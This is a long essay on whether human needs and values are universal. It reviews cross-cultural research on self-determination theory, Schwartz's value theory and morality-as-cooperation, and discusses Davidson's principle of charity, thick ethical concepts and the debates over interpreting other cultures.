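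This last result is only weak evidence that people benefit from satisfying needs they don't value. The average importance of autonomy was 4.5 out of 5 in Belgium and 4.4 in China, so few of the students can have thought it unimportant. The rival view predicts different effects where people value autonomy differently, and the two groups hardly differed in how much they valued it.

A larger study covered 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. On a widely used index of individualism, the United States scores 91, Belgium 75, China 20 and Peru 16. Chen and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire with 24 statements, which measured the frustration of each need separately from its satisfaction. A student can lack close friends without feeling that her group has shut her out, and only the second counts as frustration. The researchers used half the sample to develop the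 questionnaire and the other half to test their predictions, allowing for income, health and satisfaction with money. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Need | Satisfaction on life satisfaction | Satisfaction on vitality | Frustration on depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Competence | Not significant | 0.42 | 0.17 |

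Which need matters most depends on the kind of well-being measured. Autonomy has the largest effect on life satisfaction, competence on vitality, and relatedness on depression.

Again, Chen and colleagues found no significant differences between countries. When they combined the three needs, the result was just short of significance (a test statistic of 27.74, against a threshold of 28.87). When they kept the needs separate, the results were well short. But this part of the study included only about 100 to 150 students per country. With so few, a simple comparison of two countries would miss a real difference between correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 slightly more than half the time. So the study is fairly good evidence that autonomy matters in all four countries, but poor evidence that it matters equally.

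The researchers also asked how much students wanted various changes in their lives, such as living without pressure from others. Students who wanted such changes did not benefit more from having their needs met. But this question seems to measure what people lack more than what they value. Students wanted to increase their autonomy more when it was more frustrated and less when it was more satisfied, so a student who valued her freedom highly but already had plenty of it would score low.

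Other research that Chen and colleagues discuss has mixed results. People who avoid close relationships and say such relationships matter little still benefit from feeling close to others. But some studies that measured motives indirectly, instead of asking people about them, found that people with weaker motives benefit less from satisfying the related needs, though they still benefit. So a need could be universal and yet matter more to some people than to others.

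To make the questionnaire comparable across countries, Chen and colleagues had to remove four statements that worked differently in different places. Two statements about autonomy, having "a real say" in what one does and feeling free to do things one's own way, did not fit the Chinese data. The researchers suggest that the Chinese wording implied independence, which is a good reason to remove them if the aim is to measure willingness. But having a real say is a large part of what many people mean by autonomy, and it is what Canada's First Nations gained when they took control of their schools and clinics. The shortened questionnaire cannot be used to test whether having a real say matters equally everywhere.

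The questionnaire has since done reasonably well in a much wider test. In *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025) examined answers from 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages and found "partial-to-strong" measurement invariance. This makes it more likely that people in different countries understand the statements in similar ways, but it isn't evidence of how much they benefit from having the needs met.

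### Evidence from more countries

Tay and Diener (2011) examined 123 countries, including many much poorer than those in most psychological research. They considered six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. They measured well-being by how people evaluated their lives, their positive feelings and their negative feelings. People whose needs were met had consistently higher well-being. Food and shelter were most closely associated with how people evaluated their lives, while social support and respect were most closely associated with positive feelings. Chen and colleagues point out, though, that Tay and Diener did not take their questions directly from self-determination theory or check that the questions measured the same things in each country.

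Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe*, used survey data from 48,550 people in 27 countries and checked whether the survey's questionnaire measured needs the same way in each country. It did not reach scalar invariance but came reasonably close to metric invariance, so average scores were not directly comparable between countries but correlations roughly were. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically to make them more comparable. Happiness had a correlation of 0.53 with need satisfaction and 0.22 with household income. In every country, people whose needs were better met were happier, more satisfied with their lives and less depressed.

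Martela and colleagues had predicted that the needs would be about equally important in all the countries, but a model that assumed equal effects fitted the data worse than one that let them vary. The differences seem to have been small, though, and a sample this large can detect even small differences. Europe is also a fairly easy test for a theory about all cultures. Only two questions measured autonomy, one about making time for what one really wants to do and the other about being free to decide how to live. Jethima might do everything willingly and still say that she has little freedom to decide how to live.

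Other studies compare individualistic and collectivistic countries directly. According to Chen and colleagues, a 1999 study by Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues found that satisfaction with oneself and one's autonomy predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualistic countries, which favours the rival view. Later work has not consistently confirmed this. In *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2017) combined studies from the United States and East Asia and found a moderate correlation between autonomy and well-being, with no significant difference between the two regions.

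Newer reviews do find differences, but not always in the expected direction. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) combined studies of young people and found that autonomy was more strongly linked to well-being in collectivistic countries, the opposite of Oishi's result. Yet its link to ill-being, such as distress, was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe. Slemp, Field and colleagues (2024) reviewed 881 samples, with over 440,000 people, to study the effects of support for the three needs from parents, teachers, managers and others. The effects were generally stable across cultures, except that support for autonomy had a weaker link with willing motivation in more individualistic countries. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy helps mainly people whose culture prizes it.

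Even a consistent difference between countries would not show that people have different needs. Where almost everybody gets enough vitamin C, people who get more of it are hardly healthier than people who get less. On a long sea voyage in the eighteenth century, a little more could prevent scurvy. The need was the same, but vitamin C intake correlated much more strongly with health on the ship. Similarly, autonomy may correlate more strongly with well-being where many people have too little of it. If young people in collectivistic countries have less autonomy, this might explain why Vite and colleagues found a stronger link between autonomy and well-being there, but it would not explain their result for ill-being.

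Equal correlations would not prove that something is a need either. An evening with good music could cheer people up equally in every country without anyone being seriously harmed by missing it. The evidence about frustration and depression is more relevant, because severe depression is a serious harm. But most of the people in these studies were not severely depressed, and a slightly higher score on a questionnaire indicates much less harm than Doyal and Gough had in mind.

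### From a correlation to a need

Happy people may also find it easier to make friends, do things well and feel in charge of their lives. In that case, well-being would cause need satisfaction at least as much as the reverse. The studies by Chen and by Martela surveyed people only once, so their data can't separate these explanations.

Recent data suggest that reverse causation doesn't fully explain the link between need satisfaction and well-being. *Personality, Basic Psychological Needs, and Well-Being Across 22 Countries*, a preprint, uses two waves of the Global Flourishing Study, which covers more than 200,000 people. Need satisfaction predicted later well-being even after the researchers adjusted for people's initial well-being. This is better evidence of an effect than a single survey, although some other change, such as losing a job, could still lower both. In the same preprint, personality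 traits seemed to matter more for well-being in some cultures than in others, but these patterns depended heavily on how precisely the short questionnaires measured the traits. The same could be true of some reported cultural differences in needs.

Some of the correlation may exist because the questions overlap. In Martela's data, one question about competence asked whether people felt accomplishment from what they did, and the question about meaning asked whether what they did was valuable and worthwhile. A correlation between such similar questions is unsurprising. In Chen's questionnaire, feeling like a failure because of one's mistakes counts as frustrated competence, but depressed people often feel this way whatever caused their depression. If questions overlap in the same way in every country, they will produce similar correlations everywhere, so a consistent result is not necessarily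 evidence of a universal need.

Measures of well-being may also reflect local ideas of how people ought to feel or describe themselves. Chen's study of adolescents used self-esteem as a measure, and a student whose parents taught her not to praise herself might rate both her abilities and her self-esteem low without being worse off. In the study of four countries, the Chinese students reported the lowest life satisfaction, but fewer depressive symptoms than the Americans or Belgians. They may really have been less satisfied and less depressed, or they may have used the scales differently. Chen and colleagues tested only for metric invariance, so their results don't show which. Even to achieve metric invariance, they had to drop a question about whether everything felt like an effort, because it worked differently across the countries.

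All the participants in Chen's studies were also young. In the four-country study, all were university students and none was older than 32. Chen and colleagues think that studying poorer and less educated people would be a more rigorous test. Studying old people would be too, because a widow of 73 who feels pressured by her son may have nowhere else to go, whereas a student who feels pressured by her parents can expect to leave home soon.

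Psychologists still disagree about whether autonomy is a basic need in every culture, as Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024) note in a review of research on parenting. The disagreement is partly about the word, since some cross-cultural psychologists have used "autonomy" to mean independence. If the claim is only that people need to act willingly, then evidence that Chinese or Indian people do well without independence doesn't count against it. But this defence can make the claim too hard to disprove, because one can say that an obedient daughter obeys willingly if she is happy and feels coerced if she is unhappy.

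The theory is not empty in this way if researchers measure willingness separately from both obedience and well-being. Chen and colleagues cite studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece that at least separate willingness from obedience. The studies asked whether the adolescent or the parents made decisions in the family, and how willingly the adolescent went along with the arrangement. Who decided and how willingly the adolescent went along proved to be distinct, and across this line of research, willingness has been associated with well-being more consistently than independence has. These results could have been different, so they support the theory.

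Feeling pressured is harder to separate from feeling bad. Two statements in Chen's questionnaire describe daily life as "a chain of obligations" and as mostly things one has to do. A student who agrees with them scores as having frustrated autonomy. But someone who believes a good life consists of fulfilling obligations might agree with both statements and be proud of it. If many such people were thriving, either the theory would be wrong about them or these statements would be a poor measure of whether they act willingly. To find out which, researchers would have to ask them whether they would give up any of those obligations if they could.

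## Whether people everywhere hold the same values

A woman who is proud of her obligations and a woman who wants to be free of hers may have the same needs but different values. Values are in one respect easier to study than needs, because researchers can ask people what matters to them and compare the answers, without having to show that going without something does harm. Many of these researchers rely on a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

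### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, starts from three requirements that he thinks all human beings face. They have needs as biological organisms, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. To pursue these things together, people must be able to talk about them, so they put them into words as goals. Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third requirements, because people can't deal with each other smoothly, or keep a group together, unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others. In this way Schwartz arrives at ten values:

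| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules |
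| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

The order forms a circle, so universalism is also next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have similar aims, and people can often pursue both at once. Someone who seeks success may also gain status by it. Values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict. A person who is busy getting ahead has less time to help her friends, and one who loves novelty will find it hard to keep up old customs. When Jayanti goes out in red and her neighbours object, her self-direction conflicts with their conformity and tradition.

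The derivation is loose, so someone else might start from the same three requirements and arrive at eight values or fifteen. The circle is easier to test because it predicts which questionnaire answers will correlate.

### How a questionnaire can reveal a circle

The original questionnaire lists 56 or 57 specific values, such as equality and pleasure, each with a short explanation. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Researchers then calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of values correlate within each country. A computer program places the values on a flat map, with highly correlated pairs closer together. The results fit the theory if the specific values that belong to each of its ten broad values have their own region and the regions follow one another in the predicted order.

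Some results would not fit. If people who cared a lot about power also tended to care a lot about universalism, those two regions would be next to each other. If respect for custom had nothing to do with obedience, tradition and conformity would be far apart, and if people answered at random, there would be no regions.

The map shows how values are related, not how important they are. If everybody in a country rated tradition two points higher, tradition would rise in the national ranking, but every correlation would stay the same, because correlations depend only on how people differ from the average. So two peoples could have the same circle and very different priorities.

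Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, tested the theory on 97 samples from 44 countries, and researchers have since found evidence for the circle in 67 countries. But Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, examined 123 samples and found six, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, in which several of the ten values were not clearly distinct. People there might organise their values differently, or they might have found it strange to rate abstract nouns on a nine-point scale.

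To find out, Schwartz developed a questionnaire that gives short descriptions of people, such as a man who likes to do things in his own original way, and asks respondents how much each person is like them. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, gave it to representative samples in South Africa and Italy and to 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. The structure was close to the predicted one in all three countries, so the older questionnaire probably caused the earlier misfit, at least in Uganda. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* also reports the broad outline of the circle among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11, although all six countries were in Europe, North America or Oceania.

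The circle also predicts how the values relate to things outside the questionnaire, such as age. If age correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. In European Social Survey data on about 35,000 people in 20 countries, age had a correlation of 0.33 with tradition and −0.37 with stimulation, on the other side of the circle. The values in between followed the predicted order with one small exception, a pattern we would not expect if the ten values were unrelated.

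Some of the pattern may come from the meanings of the words. People who rate obedience highly will probably rate politeness highly too, and this tells us little about human nature. The oppositions are more informative, since a person could hold both "wealth" and "social justice" as guiding principles without contradiction. The evidence therefore supports fairly well the first of the four universal claims, that one set of terms can describe everybody's values, if "values" means broad goals like these ten.

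### A common ranking

Schwartz and Bardi then asked how important people consider each value. They used general samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. Some of the general samples were narrow. The Chinese one consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African one of employed white people in one town. Still, the three rankings are very similar:

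| Value | General samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

These are averages over nations, but most nations come close to them. When Schwartz and Bardi compared each nation's ratings with the average for the others, the mean correlation was 0.92 for the general samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Chile had the lowest correlation among the general samples, at 0.80.

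A nation's ranking can correlate this highly with the common order and still differ from it on which value comes first. If a nation moved conformity from fifth place to first and kept the other values in the common order, its rank correlation with that order would be 0.88, the same as the median for the teachers.

All the black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Their rankings had an average correlation with the common ranking of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, but they agreed closely with one another (0.92 and 0.94). Students in Fiji and the Philippines had similar priorities. Some of these samples had unclear maps, so the questionnaire may have suited them badly. But confusion alone would probably not make people in several countries give the same unusual answers. Schwartz and Bardi accept that this is a genuine alternative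 ranking. More than a billion people live in sub-Saharan Africa, so it is a large exception.

Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that the common ranking exists because it helps groups function. A group most needs its members to cooperate. It also needs them to work and solve problems, and it must let them satisfy some of their own desires so they don't lose interest in the group. Parents and leaders therefore encourage benevolence most and power least. This explanation is plausible, but like Li's argument about traditions that last, it does not show that the members are better off.

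People may also say that they care more about honesty than wealth because it sounds better. Schwartz replies that the ratings predict behaviour. In one experiment, 90 Israeli students could give up a little money so that a partner would receive more. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% did so, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups. This is good evidence that differences between people's ratings reflect real differences between the people. It is weaker evidence for the ranking of the values, because if everybody overstated their benevolence by two points, the generous students would still have higher ratings than the others.

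### Differences between countries and within them

A national average also doesn't show how much people within a country differ. One way to measure this is to divide the variance in people's answers into a part between countries and a part within them. If all Japanese people gave one answer and all Chileans another, 100% of the variance would be between countries. If the two countries had the same average, none of it would be, however much people within each country disagreed.

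Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement between countries about values. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. They concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are false. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence were important everywhere, with little disagreement. This fits self-determination theory, which treats all three as needs.

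A later study compared values with other parts of life. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?”* (2025) used the latest World Values Survey, with 87,882 people in 59 countries. Its estimates of how much of the variance lies between countries include:

| Subject of the questions | Share between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
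| Corruption | 17% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Differences between countries also accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the qualities that people want children to have. Even in the subjects where countries differed most, more of the variance was within countries than between them. The results were much the same when the researchers compared towns, regions or large cultural zones instead of countries.

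Suppose one person is chosen at random from each of two randomly chosen countries. If answers follow a bell curve and 10% of the variance is between countries, the person from the country with the higher average will give the higher answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If 31% of the variance is between countries, this rises to about 69%. So "Indians value family" may be true on average and still be a poor guide to any particular Indian. Jayanti and Banerjee, for example, are both Bengali, but they disagree about independence as sharply as two people from different countries might.

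The percentages probably understate the differences between countries, because careless or random answers add to the variance within countries but hardly change the average of a large sample. If 40% of the variance on some question were noise, a measured share of 10% would mean a true share of 10 out of 60, or about 17%. People may also judge themselves against their neighbours. A woman who prays every day might call herself very devout in Sweden but only moderately devout in a country where everyone prays daily. Fischer and Schwartz say they ruled out this effect, and national habits in using rating scales, as explanations of their results.

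They also found that only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that people within a culture share and that sets them apart from other cultures. "A culture's values" is therefore most accurate for how much people care about following the rules. It is much less accurate for benevolence, which people rate highly nearly everywhere, or for values on which compatriots disagree with each other about as much as with foreigners.

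Countries differ little over whether family is important but a great deal over sexual morality. This may partly be because the questions are so general. A son who takes his mother in and one who phones her on Sundays can both call family very important. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?”* offers another explanation, which the researchers thought of only after seeing the results. Children die if nobody looks after them, so people evolved to value family, but evolution did not fix the form a family must take. Max-Neef would call the different forms satisfiers.

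The third universal claim, that everyone weighs needs the same way, looks false if people weigh their needs roughly as they weigh their values. But most of the differences in weight are between people in the same country. The surveys do not test the second and fourth claims, about what people need and how they meet those needs. Schwartz derives his values from universal requirements, but a high rating for a value does not show that anyone would be harmed without it.

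Weights can also change. According to Schwartz, people usually give more importance to values they can act on and less to those they cannot. For example, people whose jobs let them make decisions come to care more about self-direction. But security and power matter more to people who lack them. Some of the difference in values between rich and poor countries may therefore come from people responding similarly to different circumstances, and it might shrink if those circumstances became alike. So far, growing wealth has not narrowed the differences in every value. Jackson and Medvedev, cited in the 2025 study, found that values of tolerance and self-expression have moved apart across the world, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while countries in the same region have become more alike.

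### Cooperation in 60 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, meaning situations in which everybody involved can gain. It uses anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, from hunter-gatherer bands to modern states, rather than questionnaires, which reach only people who will fill them in. The theory predicts that people in every culture will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. It includes bravery and deference because rivals avoid a more harmful fight when they display their strength and give way to the stronger.

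Curry and colleagues searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics, norms and related subjects, and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Before discussing their differences, the three coders agreed moderately well overall but poorly about fairness, because the third had counted all kinds of sharing as fairness. Their final set contained 962 judgements, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered morally good.

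The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer wrote that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property, and Curry and colleagues suggest that admiration for boldness outweighed that respect in this case. They may be right, but they could explain away many other exceptions with their general rule that people condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a greater one.

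The result is less complete than 961 out of 962 suggests. On average, Curry and colleagues found evidence about 4.4 of the seven behaviours in each society, so they had none for more than a third of the 420 combinations of society and behaviour. They did not count these gaps against the theory, which is reasonable because an ethnographer may not have mentioned bravery, for example. But this means they showed only that no society is on record as condemning any of the seven, not that every society approves of all of them. They also did not code for indifference, although they say that they would have noticed it and that there were no cases. The coding rules favoured approval too, since even a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as positive.

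The categories are also broad. Taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises both count as reciprocity, so a society that admires vengeance and one that admires mercy can get the same score. Respect for property includes not stealing "from your group at least", so a people that admires raids on its neighbours could still count as respecting property. Max-Neef's need for participation has the same weakness, because both obedience and dissent can satisfy it.

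Even so, the study is good evidence against the most extreme relativism. If moral codes varied without limit, we would expect some of the 60 societies to regard helping one's family or returning a favour as wrong in itself. But two societies could approve of all seven behaviours and still regularly choose differently when two of them conflict. Curry and colleagues found 18 passages describing such conflicts, and in nine of these a person had to choose between family and group.

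### Values that nobody asked about

In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association accepted that all societies have ideas of right and wrong, but argued that one people may consider something anti-social that another considers a human right. This is compatible with Schwartz's and Curry's findings, because people can share ten broad values and still disagree about nearly every particular case. Critics of value surveys think people's values are found in those particular cases.

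One of their complaints is that a questionnaire cannot reveal a value its designers never thought of. To meet this objection, Schwartz invited researchers in 18 countries to add up to six values they thought were missing. The additions correlated with the existing ten values as expected and did not produce an eleventh. This offers some reassurance, but the researchers were already working with his survey, and they or Schwartz assigned each addition to one of the ten values in advance. Schwartz says that nobody can test definitively whether the list is complete.

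A related problem is that the ten scores include only items that have nearly the same meaning in different cultures, because researchers need this measurement invariance to make fair comparisons. The scores therefore leave out any value that means one thing in Lagos and another in Lima, or that matters only in Lagos. As a result, the common ranking does not show that most values have a similar meaning or matter across cultures.

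Broad words can also hide disagreement among people who give identical ratings. Benevolence, in Schwartz's sense, is concern for the people one often deals with. Banerjee and Jayanti might both rate it 7, but he thinks it requires the generations to live together and she thinks it does not. It is sometimes right to say that such people share a value and differ only over how to act on it. But this description can make their agreement empty, just as reclassifying every difference in needs as a difference in satisfiers can make the claim that people share the same needs empty.

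Many anthropologists object more fundamentally to studying values apart from the situations in which people act on them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) credits the anthropologist Clifford Geertz with the idea that a "thick" description of values includes the purposes and social setting that make an action intelligible. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, so his method leaves this detail out by design. Schwartz and Bardi concede part of the point, saying that rating abstract values out of context is an unsuitable task for some of the world's population. Curry and colleagues began with detailed descriptions, but they also removed context when they reduced more than 600,000 words to 962 positive or negative ratings.

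On a questionnaire, Jayanti would probably get a high score for self-direction, and so would a student in Ohio who wants to choose his own career. The score would not show what her red clothes mean to her as a Bengali widow. Lamb's interviews do show this, but they don't show how many other widows would like to wear red.

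## Describing another way of life in shared terms

Lamb can explain in English why red clothes matter to a Bengali widow, which is some evidence for the first of the four universal claims, that one set of terms can describe everybody's values. But translating another people's values, understanding them and endorsing them are different things that are easy to confuse. A translator finds words for what Jayanti's neighbours say when they object to a widow in red. An interpreter understands why a widow's clothes matter to them. Someone who endorses their view thinks that widows should not wear red. Most of Lamb's readers can probably translate and understand the objection without endorsing it.

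Some relativists think that people in different cultures may divide up the world with such different concepts, or "conceptual schemes", that neither group could translate the other's thoughts into its own language. If so, we might be unable to describe some people's values.

### Why wholly alien values would be unrecognisable

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody can make sense of this possibility. He noticed that its defenders tend to undermine it by their own example. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that Hopi contained a metaphysics alien to English, used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Davidson's main argument concerns a language that we could not translate at all:

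1. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, they cannot translate each other's languages.
2. An untranslatable language would still have to do something that makes it a language, such as organising the world or fitting the facts.
3. People can only organise things that are already distinct, as someone organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. So a language that organises the world must pick out many of the things that ours does, and we could start translating it.
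4. A language that fits the facts is just one whose sentences are largely true.
5. We have no idea of what it is for foreign sentences to be true apart from our ability to translate them.
6. So we could never have reason to think that something was a language and also that it was wholly untranslatable.

The fifth step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must say of each sentence when it is true. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German sentence. This step is the easiest to doubt. For half a century before anyone could read the Linear B tablets from Crete, archaeologists were sure that they recorded a language. Davidson could reply that the archaeologists were sure partly because the tablets looked like lists of goods with numbers beside them, so they already assumed that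 the writers counted much as we do.

Davidson then considers languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged its position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that he uses the word differently. You can work out what he means only by assuming something about what he believes, and vice versa.

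To interpret a completely unknown language, we have to begin by assuming that its speakers are right about most things. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. For example, if speakers say a certain sentence when it rains and at no other time, we guess that it means that it is raining. Davidson thinks charity is necessary because without it we could not assign any meaning to what people say, and so could not find them mistaken about anything. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, also takes the main lesson to be that charity is not optional.

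Davidson extended the argument to values in *Expressing Evaluations* and *The Objectivity of Values*. An interpreter starts from the sentences a person would prefer to be true, and must work out from these preferences what the person means, believes and wants, all at once. Davidson thinks she can do this only if she assumes the person wants much the same things as she does, in response to the same objects. She needs to assume only enough agreement "to give point to our differences". On this view, if we could not understand a creature at all in terms of our own beliefs and values, we would have no grounds for thinking it had alien values, or any thoughts.

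### How much agreement interpretation requires

Most of the agreement that Davidson needs is trivial. One of his own examples of an evaluation is that sharp knives are better than dull ones. Jayanti and her neighbours also agree that clean water is better than dirty water, that it is bad for a child to fall ill, and on countless similar things. Suppose they agree on 98% of such judgements, and the rest are about what a widow may wear, where she may go and whom she must obey. They would understand each other perfectly well, but those few disagreements could still make her life miserable.

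The argument does go somewhat beyond trivialities. Davidson says that the more basic a norm is to making sense of someone, the less meaning we can give to the idea that we disagree with them about it. An interpreter could hardly make sense of people who never preferred what they thought better, or who saw nothing bad in pain, hunger or the death of those they loved. These values are important and overlap with most lists of universal needs. But a people could share all of them and still keep slaves, if they cared less about the slaves' pain than their own.

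Interpretation may not even require agreement. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed that we attribute to people the beliefs and desires we could understand them having in their position, whether or not we agree with them. An interpreter who follows this rule can easily attribute false beliefs to people who had no way of knowing better. Davidson earlier wrote of counting people right, but he later described the aim as making their words and actions intelligible, which is closer to Grandy's rule.

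Davidson also makes the stronger claim that we should expect people who know all the facts and fully understand each other to agree on their basic values. If ignorance or confusion can't explain a difference, he thinks we have probably misinterpreted somebody. This seems too strong. Banerjee and Jayanti speak the same language, and neither seems confused about what living alone involves. The only reason to think they mean different things by their words is that they disagree.

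The death of Captain Cook shows how charity can go wrong. *Different cultures, different rationalities?* (Lukes, 2000) discusses a dispute between the anthropologists Marshall Sahlins and Gananath Obeyesekere about whether the Hawaiians took James Cook for their god Lono. Cook reached Hawaii in late 1778, during the festival that marked Lono's yearly return. His ships sailed clockwise round the island, as Hawaiians did when they carried the god's image. The Hawaiians wrapped Cook in cloth, had him hold out his arms and fed him pig as part of the festival's rituals. A broken mast forced him to come back after the festival. This time the Hawaiians were hostile, and a crowd killed him when he tried to take their king hostage.

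Obeyesekere thinks the Hawaiians were too practical to mistake Captain Cook for a god, and were making him a chief. He regards the story of Cook's divinity as a European myth about gullible savages. Sahlins replies that Obeyesekere has given the Hawaiians a European idea of what is reasonable. Translators render the Hawaiian word *akua* as "god", and according to Sahlins, the *akua* Lono could take many forms, some of them human. The belief that Cook was Lono sounds absurd in English partly because "god" suggests a being quite unlike a sea captain.

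Lukes calls Obeyesekere's approach Davidsonian and prefers Sahlins's. But Davidson's principle of charity requires only overall agreement, and his example of the yawl shows that he would check the translation first when a belief looks absurd. On that reading, the principle supports Sahlins's approach. It misleads only an interpreter who insists that people agree with her on every point. Lukes rejects Sahlins's further conclusion that different cultures have different rationalities, because he thinks that people in every culture try to understand the world correctly.

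### Words that describe and evaluate

*Akua* was hard to translate because it belonged to a system of ritual, and many value words are hard to translate for a similar reason. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "generous" do, and thin if it only evaluates, as "good" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams in 1985. He seems to have adapted it from Geertz's "thick" descriptions, a phrase Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Thick descriptions need not evaluate anything, but they depend on the details of a way of life, as many thick concepts do. "Chaste", for example, depends on a kind of sexual morality, and "noble" on a kind of honour.

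Suppose an outsider notices that the people she is studying call a woman chaste if she has no sex outside marriage, and this rule fits every case she has seen. She still may not know whether they would call a remarried widow chaste, or a wife who flirted but went no further. The answer depends on why they care about chastity. Flirting may be harmless if they care about the certainty of fatherhood, but as bad as adultery if they care about a family's reputation. The philosopher John McDowell argued from examples like this that nobody could learn to apply such a word to new cases without seeing its evaluative point, which would mean that a dictionary entry in neutral terms is never enough.

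This is a real difficulty for translators, but it doesn't show that only believers can understand a thick concept. Williams thought that a perceptive observer could learn to predict how people would use the word without sharing their values. To do this, she would have to imagine what the word was for, because a list of past cases wouldn't be enough. Novelists and anthropologists often understand other people's concepts in this way.

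Philippa Foot's work suggests that understanding might force people to agree. She argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If "rude" is a criticism, a speaker who knows the facts and the meaning of the word must criticise the act. Critics usually reply by applying the same argument to "lewd". Many people know what others call lewd, and accept that a certain dance is an overt sexual display, but see nothing wrong with it. They may refuse to use the word, or use it ironically. Foot's defenders can say that refusing to call the dance lewd doesn't stop it being lewd, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever one calls it. Even so, people who refuse to condemn the dance have not misunderstood anyone.

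### Herder, Winch and Taylor

Herder advised feeling one's way into another people's life, including their time, climate and whole history. The philosopher Michael Forster reads this as a demand for patient study of language and circumstances, rather than an appeal to intuition, aimed at imagining what it was like to see and want things as these people did. An outsider may project her own feelings onto them and be just as confident, so the method needs a check, such as whether she can predict what they will praise next. Understanding a people also doesn't guarantee being able to translate their way of life, because someone who learns to live among strangers may have no words to explain them to her family at home.

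The British philosopher Peter Winch thought the interpreter would have to change her own language. As Lukes recounts, Winch was criticising a study of the Azande of central Africa by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. The Azande believed that men inherited witchcraft from their fathers, which seems to imply that one proven witch makes his whole male line witches. The Azande did not draw this conclusion, and Evans-Pritchard thought they had left a contradiction unresolved. Winch replied in 1964 that the European was mistaken to press Zande ideas where they did not naturally go. He thought these ideas were never a theory like those of science. Zande rites perhaps expressed an acceptance that life is at the mercy of chance, and gave people a way to deal with misfortune and the resentments it causes.

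English has no category much like Zande magic, so Winch wanted English speakers to extend their idea of what makes sense to include one. They could start from birth, death and sexual relations, which he thought set limits on what any human life can be about. This is close to Nussbaum's list of shared problems and Berlin's idea of a human horizon. Winch denied that he was a relativist, since he held that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent of those beliefs. But his account makes it hard to see how an outsider could ever conclude that the Azande were wrong about witchcraft.

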